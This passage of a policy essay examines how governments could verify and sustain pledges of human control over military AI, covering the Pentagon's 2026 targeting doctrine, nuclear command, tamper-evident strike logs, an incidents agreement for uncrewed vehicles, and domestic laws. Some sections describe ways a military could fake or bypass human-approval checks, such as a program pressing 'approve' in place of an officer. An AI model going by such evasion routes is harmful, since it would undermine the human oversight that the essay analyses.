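Two dangers do not depend on bias. First, commanders can order staff to accept any recommendation above a certain score. The order itself would breach the pledge, and a rival could prove the breach only by obtaining the order. Second, AI can greatly increase the number of targets. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies used to leave many alone because they could not find or strike them all. Human analysts might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system might produce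 50 a day. Even if every approval were careful and lawful, the destruction could far exceed what the same army would once have caused.

### A doctrine that changed in private

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how the armed forces choose and attack targets. Bloomberg reported the change in late June after seeing internal documents, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The public edition still dated from 2018.

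Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language summary from the Russian state news agency, says that humans initiate actions under the present rules, but that the doctrine allows for a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control. The American Joint Staff replied that the revision followed years of study. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's blog post, describes the move to AI-initiated action as if it had already happened. Outsiders cannot be sure which account is right without the doctrine's text.

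A commander who supervised strikes started by software would arguably still be "involved" in them. The new doctrine may therefore be compatible with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's November statement about humans always being involved in military decisions. It would be much harder to reconcile with a promise that humans will start every attack.

In this case, the leak came two months after the approval, and a Chinese reader could then find a summary within about a day. China has no independent press to expose a change in its own targeting rules, so analysts rely on scraps such as procurement notices. According to Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Georgetown researchers went through thousands of these notices and found prototypes for AI that can identify and strike targets. The notices show what the Chinese armed forces want to buy, but not who must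 approve a strike. China therefore probably has a better chance of detecting an American breach than the United States has of detecting a Chinese one, which gives American officials a reason to distrust a matching promise.

### Nuclear warning and command

In a nuclear launch, satellites and radars detect something, officers judge whether it is an attack, a leader decides what to do, and crews carry out the order. Software could replace the officers' judgment entirely without breaking the Lima pledge, but doing so would break the broader promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022.

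In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* repeats the common view that the case shows the value of a human in the loop. If software had assessed the warning and passed only its conclusion upwards, a leader might have seen a confident report of an attack. Better software might also have spotted the fault before Petrov did. In both cases a person would still have made the decision, and a foreign government would have seen nothing unusual.

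If a government let software order a launch, only a few officers and engineers would know in peacetime. Other countries could see missiles leave their silos but not whether a person or software had given the order, so even a nuclear war might not reveal the breach. A government could reveal such a system, because automatic retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Yet the Soviet leadership kept its Dead Hand system secret, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s.

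### What partial checks could show

No check would reveal everything, but several could raise the chance of catching a breach. Governments resist them because, as Coe and Vaynman explain, monitoring also helps a rival plan an attack. This problem is especially serious for military AI because anyone who knows when a system makes mistakes can cause them deliberately, for example with decoys.

Governments could exchange test records showing that a weapon stops when told to, or how often officers catch errors that testers have planted among a system's recommendations. The rate at which officers catch errors would be much more direct evidence of human control than a promise. But a military could stage the test or train staff specially for it, and an enemy could learn from a low score that false data gets through.

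The two sides could exchange doctrine that sets out who must approve what. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends that states set out in doctrine how they will keep up civilian protection when they use AI. Published rules would also make it easier for others to notice if a later government changed them. However, a secret annex could contradict the published rules, and an enemy that knew each strike needed approval over a radio link would know to jam that link. Even allies word their rules differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while British policy requires "appropriate human oversight".

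**Tamper-evident logs.** Cryptography could commit a military to its records without disclosing them. A hash function, H, turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file changes the whole string. Each new link in the log would combine the previous link with the hash of the latest strike record:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(recordᵢ))

Every midnight, the military would send its rival the latest link. The rival would learn nothing about the strikes, but nobody could alter an earlier record without breaking the chain. After a disputed attack, the military could open one record and give only the hashes of the others. An investigator could then check that the record was the original.

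The method proves that nobody changed a record later, but a record can be false from the start. A unit could leave out some strikes or run a program that pressed "approve" in place of a human. The log also cannot show whether an officer thought before approving a strike. It could show how long the officer took, and a thousand approvals of five seconds each would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. A military that worked that way would therefore refuse to open the log.

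Governments could report malfunctions and let outsiders investigate. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, proposes independent investigations with binding access, modelled on international aviation rules, and disclosure of algorithms for reviews after strikes. It argues that states would welcome monitoring if their systems were as precise as their makers claim, but accurate weapons also have secrets worth protecting. Air-crash investigations work partly because every airline benefits from the lessons, whereas an army that shared such lessons would be helping its enemy. Governments that reported malfunctions honestly would also look worse than those that reported nothing.

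Inspectors could check, without seeing the targeting software, that randomly chosen weapons will not fire unless a separate control station sends a coded approval. But technicians could load a different program after the inspectors left, and the test would not show that a person had sent the approval. For decision-support systems, there may be nothing to inspect except computers that also hold a country's intelligence.

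Some officers might accept outside scrutiny. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) found in a survey experiment that international oversight increased trust in military AI among students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. But the students were judging hypothetical systems and were not being asked to show records to China.

### Can a vague promise still matter?

Without agreed definitions, even perfect evidence might not prove a breach. Lushenko notes that people use "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement" interchangeably and that it is unclear how to measure either. If a government has promised control without defining it and one of its officers approves a target in five seconds, the government can still claim to have kept its promise because a human decided. A rival that calls this a breach cannot cite a rule that forbids it.

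Defenders of vague pledges reply that governments often agree on a principle before its details, and that a shared phrase gives them something to argue over. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to talk regularly about safety at sea but did not settle rules for encounters until 2014. A public promise also gives officers, legislators and journalists at home a standard to quote against their own government, even if foreigners cannot inspect anything. But vagueness can hide disagreement, as it did in the principles that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972.

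The best evidence that a human-control pledge commits a government to something is that some governments avoid making one. Hiebert reports that a Russian diplomat told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". If such a pledge committed a government to nothing, Russia could have made one without giving anything up.

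## How could a human-control pledge be made to outlast its signatories?

Nobody outside an armed force can see whether a human or a machine makes its decisions, so a new leader has little reason to keep a bare promise of human control. Most proposals for making the promise last tie it to something more durable, such as behaviour a rival can observe or a law a successor would have to repeal. Each borrows from an older arrangement, and the borrowed parts don't always suit a pledge about human control.

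### An incidents agreement for machines

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who have both worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The agreement would be a confidence-building measure, a step such as notification or shared rules that rivals take to avoid a war neither wants. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) had already suggested using confidence-building measures, a Cold War tool, to manage the risks of military AI.

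A rival can't read a drone's program but can watch what the drone does, so the proposed agreement would regulate behaviour. Its main model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. Horowitz and Scharre also cite maritime prize law, which told warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade) which vessels they could attack and how to treat the crews. Captains were out of contact for long periods, so governments had to settle their conduct in advance, much as programmers now do for drones.

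One proposed rule would have vehicles signal how autonomous they are, with lights, paint or radio broadcasts. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) turns the idea into draft rules for the United States and China, but these would be hard to verify. Each side could check a vessel's position, speed, lights and broadcasts, but not whether a program or a remote operator was steering, or how the vessel would respond to an attack. It therefore couldn't confirm that a light meaning "nobody is steering" was accurate. A signal that a vessel has lost control would be more useful because its owner usually wants others to believe it, although a government could also use it to excuse an intrusion.

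Radar can show whether a drone has entered a keep-out zone, but governments would struggle to agree on the map. Horowitz and Scharre suggest demilitarised zones, airliner routes, disputed waters and other countries' exclusive economic zones. Collisions would be most dangerous where ownership is disputed, but staying out of those places can look like giving up a claim. Beijing has also long wanted to push American surveillance away from its coast, and a ban on drones in other countries' economic zones would achieve much of that.

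Proposals differ on when a machine may fire. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a government could announce that its autonomous ship will fire back if fired upon. If every country's machines shot only second, none would start a fight. In a joint American and Chinese discussion of Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, instead proposed requiring a person to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as air intercepts. Kahl's rule is a real human-control pledge, but outsiders couldn't verify it, and it would need an exception for the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. The shoot-second rule is easier to check, since witnesses can often tell who fired first, but it lets a machine decide to kill.

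An agreement for uncrewed vehicles would fill a gap. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and eventually collided with it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, the fighter's manoeuvres would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. But according to the 2024 CNAS report, a rule probably would not have stopped the Russian pilot, who meant to interfere.

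### One collision, with and without rules

Suppose Arland, one of the two invented neighbours with the air-defence pledge, sends an uncrewed vessel to survey a strait that Bostria also claims. At two in the morning, its software mistakes the wake of a Bostrian patrol ship for the ship itself, and the vessel turns the wrong way and rams the ship, drowning two sailors.

Without rules, the captain radios the vessel and gets no answer. He can't tell whether somebody steered it into his ship or whether others are coming. His navy orders its ships to sink any uncrewed vessel within two miles. Arland's engineers find the fault by breakfast, but they have nobody to tell, and their government doesn't want to admit a software error publicly. By noon Bostria has sunk another vessel, which was working properly.

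If rules are in place, the vessel has been broadcasting its identity all night. After the collision it stops and signals that it is out of control. Arland's duty officer phones Bostria's within half an hour, halts every vessel of the same type, and offers the vessel's last ten minutes of navigation records. At the yearly review, officers from both navies study the track and agree that uncrewed vessels will stay a mile from crewed ships at night.

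The phone call is evidence, though not proof, that the collision was an accident. Suppose Bostria's analysts first put the chance of a deliberate attack at 10%. They think Arland would call promptly after nine in ten accidents, and after half of attacks, as cover. The call lowers the chance of an attack to about 6%. If Arland must also hand over a convincing record, and could fake one after only a fifth of its attacks, the chance falls to about 2%. If the rules require a call and none comes, the chance of an attack rises to about 36%. Without an agreement, Bostria could infer much less from silence, because Arland would have had no duty to call.

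Bostria could cheat too. A navy may crowd a drone on purpose to learn how its software reacts, a danger the 2024 CNAS report mentions in a note. The drone's navigation record would help to show this, which gives Arland a reason to share it. But sharing it would also reveal what the drone's sensors can detect.

The yearly review matters most for survival because it gives officers on both sides a reason to defend the arrangement to a new leader. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum with agreed definitions, notification procedures and reviews after incidents. Physical military incidents would go to existing defence channels, including the US–China maritime talks. Godek and Elmgren say such meetings last when they are regular and narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks were regular and narrow, but China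 still suspended them in 2022.

Exercises suggest that rules of this kind could also be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when they are needed most, according to War on the Rocks. A government may then want to use drones, because losing one can show resolve without anyone dying. In 2020 Indian and Chinese troops killed one another on a border where their governments had agreed to limit weapons. The 2024 CNAS report notes that they fought with fists and clubs, so the limits may have saved lives even though they didn't prevent the clash.

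CNAS would begin modestly, with a declaration by the United States and its allies, which they could suspend at any time. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a wargame thought such rules worth adopting even if China rejected or broke them. The right to suspend the rules makes them easy to accept, but a new president could suspend them on the first day in office.

### Laws, budgets and offices

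A pledge is harder for a successor to drop if it has domestic backing, and in the United States the obvious form is a statute. The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would write a requirement for human judgment into law. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive and would leave the details to the department, as the Arms Control Association reports.

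The 1992 US ban on exporting landmines has lasted. The nuclear testing law of the same year lost its force when India and Pakistan triggered its release clause, although neither was the rival that American planners worried about.

A law would still need a release clause, because without one a president would have to wait for Congress to act while a rival moved ahead. Congress could let a limit lapse 60 days after the president certified that China had abandoned its own. Seismic records could support such a certificate for large nuclear tests, but a certificate about human control would rest on secret intelligence about a rival's software. A president who wanted to escape the limit could allege a breach that nobody could disprove, and a president who had found a real breach might be unable to prove it.

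How much this matters depends on what the law covers. A human should probably approve American nuclear launches whatever China does, since automating them would not make the United States safer from an automated Chinese launch system. Horowitz and Scharre similarly say that a state that wants strict control for its own reasons may not need to verify its rival's. Drones are different because, if jamming cuts the link to their operators, a law requiring human approval of every strike would stop American drones from attacking while Chinese ones continued.

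China has no close equivalent to an American statute, because the party controls the legislature and could set a law aside. China's best way to make the pledge last may be to repeat it. If the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons appeared in every white paper on arms control, foreign analysts would notice if it were dropped, as they did when the no-first-use pledge was missing in 2013.

Congress can also attach conditions to funding. Its 1985 bar on American anti-satellite tests worked because a test needs a missile and a launch crew, which require funding. Changing a drone's setting from "ask the operator" to "attack" costs almost nothing, so a spending ban would not prevent it. Congress could instead withhold part of the budget for buying autonomous weapons until the Pentagon reported how often it had waived its senior review. Legislators would have to renew the condition every year, and a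 president's party could drop it.

The remaining option is to make an office's staff answerable for the pledge. Asia Society argues that each side needs institutions with enough authority to sustain agreements. It counts at least seven Chinese government bodies, besides the armed forces, with a stake in AI safety and finds none clearly empowered to judge the risks of advanced models. The US Treasury runs a dialogue that touches on weapons the department doesn't control. The contrast between the Pentagon's directive and the Political Declaration suggests that the pledge would be better placed in an office that weapons programmes already need, such as the one that organises the senior reviews. Even a useful office can lose its budget, as the Pentagon's test office may.

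Private suppliers are less able to hold a government to a pledge than they may appear. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action.

### A narrow promise in one agreed text

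A broad promise about "military decisions", like the one Bessent described after Shenzhen, would be easy for a successor to dismiss as impractical or to reinterpret until it required nothing. A promise about nuclear launches is harder to escape, because there are few such decisions and governments already reserve them for their leaders.

Even a narrow promise needs definitions. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have agreed no definitions and no way to hold anyone to account. A defined version might say that no computer system will order a nuclear launch, or carry one out unless an authorised person has ordered that launch. The words "that launch" rule out an order given years in advance to a system like the Soviet Dead Hand, which the word "control" may not. A further clause could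 promise that the person will see the evidence of an attack as well as the software's conclusion. But China may object to that if it is moving towards launch-on-warning, and the clause offers no protection if one side refuses it.

American and Chinese authors have both proposed promises about equipment, which would be easier to define than control. Horowitz and Scharre suggested banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, bombers and other vehicles that are meant to return. *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (Xiao Junyong, 2026) proposes that the two countries prohibit putting nuclear weapons on autonomous systems. Xiao, a law professor in Beijing, was responding to calls in the United States for such weapons in the Asia-Pacific. The overlap is encouraging, but an outsider can't easily see what a drone submarine carries. The Pentagon also has a policy of not discussing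 which ships and aircraft carry nuclear weapons, and a pledge that no uncrewed ones do would conflict with that policy.

Kahl would have the two states also promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. This would protect the Lima pledge from one likely cause of failure, because a government that fears losing contact with its missiles has a motive to automate them. But breaches of the new promise would be secret and hard to attribute, as with the 2015 promise on commercial hacking.

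The two governments also need to sign the same text. They did not do so in Lima or, as far as the public record shows, in Shenzhen. To draft a joint text in both languages, officials would have to settle whether "control" means the same as the Chinese term, and a later government would have something definite to confirm. A joint text could still be vague, as the principles that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972 were.

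### What should a new leader's silence mean?

After Lima, Trump neither confirmed nor withdrew the pledge, and there was no rule for how Beijing should interpret that. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, urged Trump to reaffirm the nuclear commitment in Beijing and to let experts work out what it means in practice. Xiao Qian (2025), a Chinese participant in the discussion that Kahl joined, called the Lima understanding a valuable precedent, so there was some Chinese interest too. Trump went to Beijing but does not appear to have reaffirmed the pledge.

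A standing rule for confirming the pledge would not depend on one summit. It could give each new leader six months to confirm the pledge in writing and specify what happens if the leader says nothing.

In the model of an inherited promise, it matters a great deal whether a new leader's silence ends the pledge or continues it. Suppose that half of all new leaders would restate the pledge, 40% would say nothing and 10% would revoke it. If silence ends the pledge, it has a 50% chance of passing to the next leader, and a leader will keep it only if the rival detects at least 61% of breaches. If silence continues it, the chance is 90%, and the rival needs to detect only about 12%. The 1972 agreement has the same advantage because it renews automatically.

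The default works only if the other side believes in it. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) thinks Beijing is unlikely to offer enough for major deals on technology and Taiwan because Beijing expects Washington to return to competitive actions eventually. A Chinese official who expects that may treat American silence as the beginning of a withdrawal, whatever the pledge's text says.

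A fixed date could also backfire by prompting American presidents to review the human-control pledge. Presidents of each party have already rewritten the other's landmine policy. Officials rather than leaders could confirm the pledge at a routine yearly meeting, which would attract less attention. This would especially help in China, where nobody knows when the next leader will take over.

### Enough members to lose one

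A pledge with many members might survive one member's departure, but only if the others have reason to stay. Suppose each of three countries has an independent 80% chance of keeping a pledge through its next change of leader. If the pledge collapses when any one of them drops it, it has a 51% chance of surviving. If two members are enough to keep it going, the chance is about 90%. Adding members makes a pledge more fragile unless the rest agree in advance to continue without whoever leaves.

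Few rivals would agree to that. Seven countries and the European Union made the Iran nuclear deal, but one American president effectively ended it because the others could not replace what the United States had promised. China would gain little from Portuguese or Bahraini restraint if Washington walked away. A pledge is easier to sustain when its members are not rivals, which may be why the promise not to destroy satellites with missiles still has dozens of members.

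Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that middle powers should keep the REAIM summits on military AI going, however much or little the United States and China take part. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have hosted the summits, which could take over the practical training that the Political Declaration used to offer. Horowitz and Kahn think armed forces want advice on using AI safely, which gives them a reason to attend no matter who governs in Washington.

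RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) objects that none of the 35 countries that signed the last summit's document has the computing power or data to trigger a global catastrophe, so the United States and China should negotiate directly. This objection is sound for nuclear command but less convincing for drones, which don't need a giant data centre and which many smaller countries build, buy and fire.

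Wider groups can also supply wording that rivals can share. The 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea came from a naval forum of 21 countries, and the United States and China then referred to it in their own memorandum, so neither had to accept the other's draft. China refused the Western nuclear formula in Seoul in 2024, and a text that it helped to write might do better. But adding countries can also weaken the pledge. The United States had no public supporters when it issued its Declaration in February 2023, and more than 50 countries joined after the nuclear passage was removed. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) urged Washington to seek agreement on that passage again.

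### The case against

Some critics think the effort is a mistake, because a promise that nobody can check restrains only the government that keeps it. In *AI Dialogue with China*, the free-market R Street Institute advised Washington to talk to Beijing but sign nothing. Its two examples are Japan, which left the naval treaties in 1934 after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around the limits, and the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew in secret despite a ban that others obeyed.

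Horowitz and Scharre, who support confidence-building, concede that democracies are more likely to comply with agreements because their bureaucracies enforce them. Once the Pentagon turned a pledge into rules, lawyers and officers would apply them whether or not China did the same. Stokes and Remler, who also support confidence-building, admit that Beijing's record on the 2015 hacking deal is a reason for vigilance.

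The harm from a one-sided promise depends on the value of what a country gives up. The United States lost little by keeping the biological weapons ban while Moscow cheated, because it did not want the weapons. A country would also lose little by promising human control of nuclear launches. But critics are right that promising human approval of every drone strike could lose a battle. The R Street Institute favours crisis channels and voluntary norms, and objects mainly to enforceable limits on AI.

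American officials also worry about speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, even if they made them badly. According to the 2024 CNAS report, self-imposed limits on lethal autonomy would probably not last in a major war with China. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, described a "competing tension" between setting guardrails and keeping the American advantage, according to *Hegseth* (Mitchell, 2026). In Townhall, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, proposed a "competition floor", below which the two countries would coordinate on a few shared dangers and above which America would go as fast as it could. A ban on automated nuclear launches would fit below that floor, but a rule for every drone would not.

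The sovereignty objection is much stronger against a UN body that could set rules for American forces than against a bilateral promise that Washington could leave with six months' notice. But the easier a pledge is to leave, the less it reassures anyone, so answering the objection this way weakens the pledge.

Others think voluntary promises require too little. Kimball wants a formal commitment on nuclear launches, ideally a binding one, with regular reports from the armed forces and independent audits. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar who also replied to Sisson, expects technical agreements to stay fragile without political trust and, eventually, legal instruments. A weak pledge could replace a strong one and then lapse, as the Political Declaration did.

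But governments can also leave a treaty, as happened with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or secretly break it, as happened with the biological weapons ban. A new treaty may also take a long time. Yang reports that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, thinks a global convention on military AI is unlikely in the short term and has called for pragmatic dialogue in the meantime. Under the Geneva timetable, Trump's successor will probably decide whether the United States accepts binding rules for autonomous weapons.
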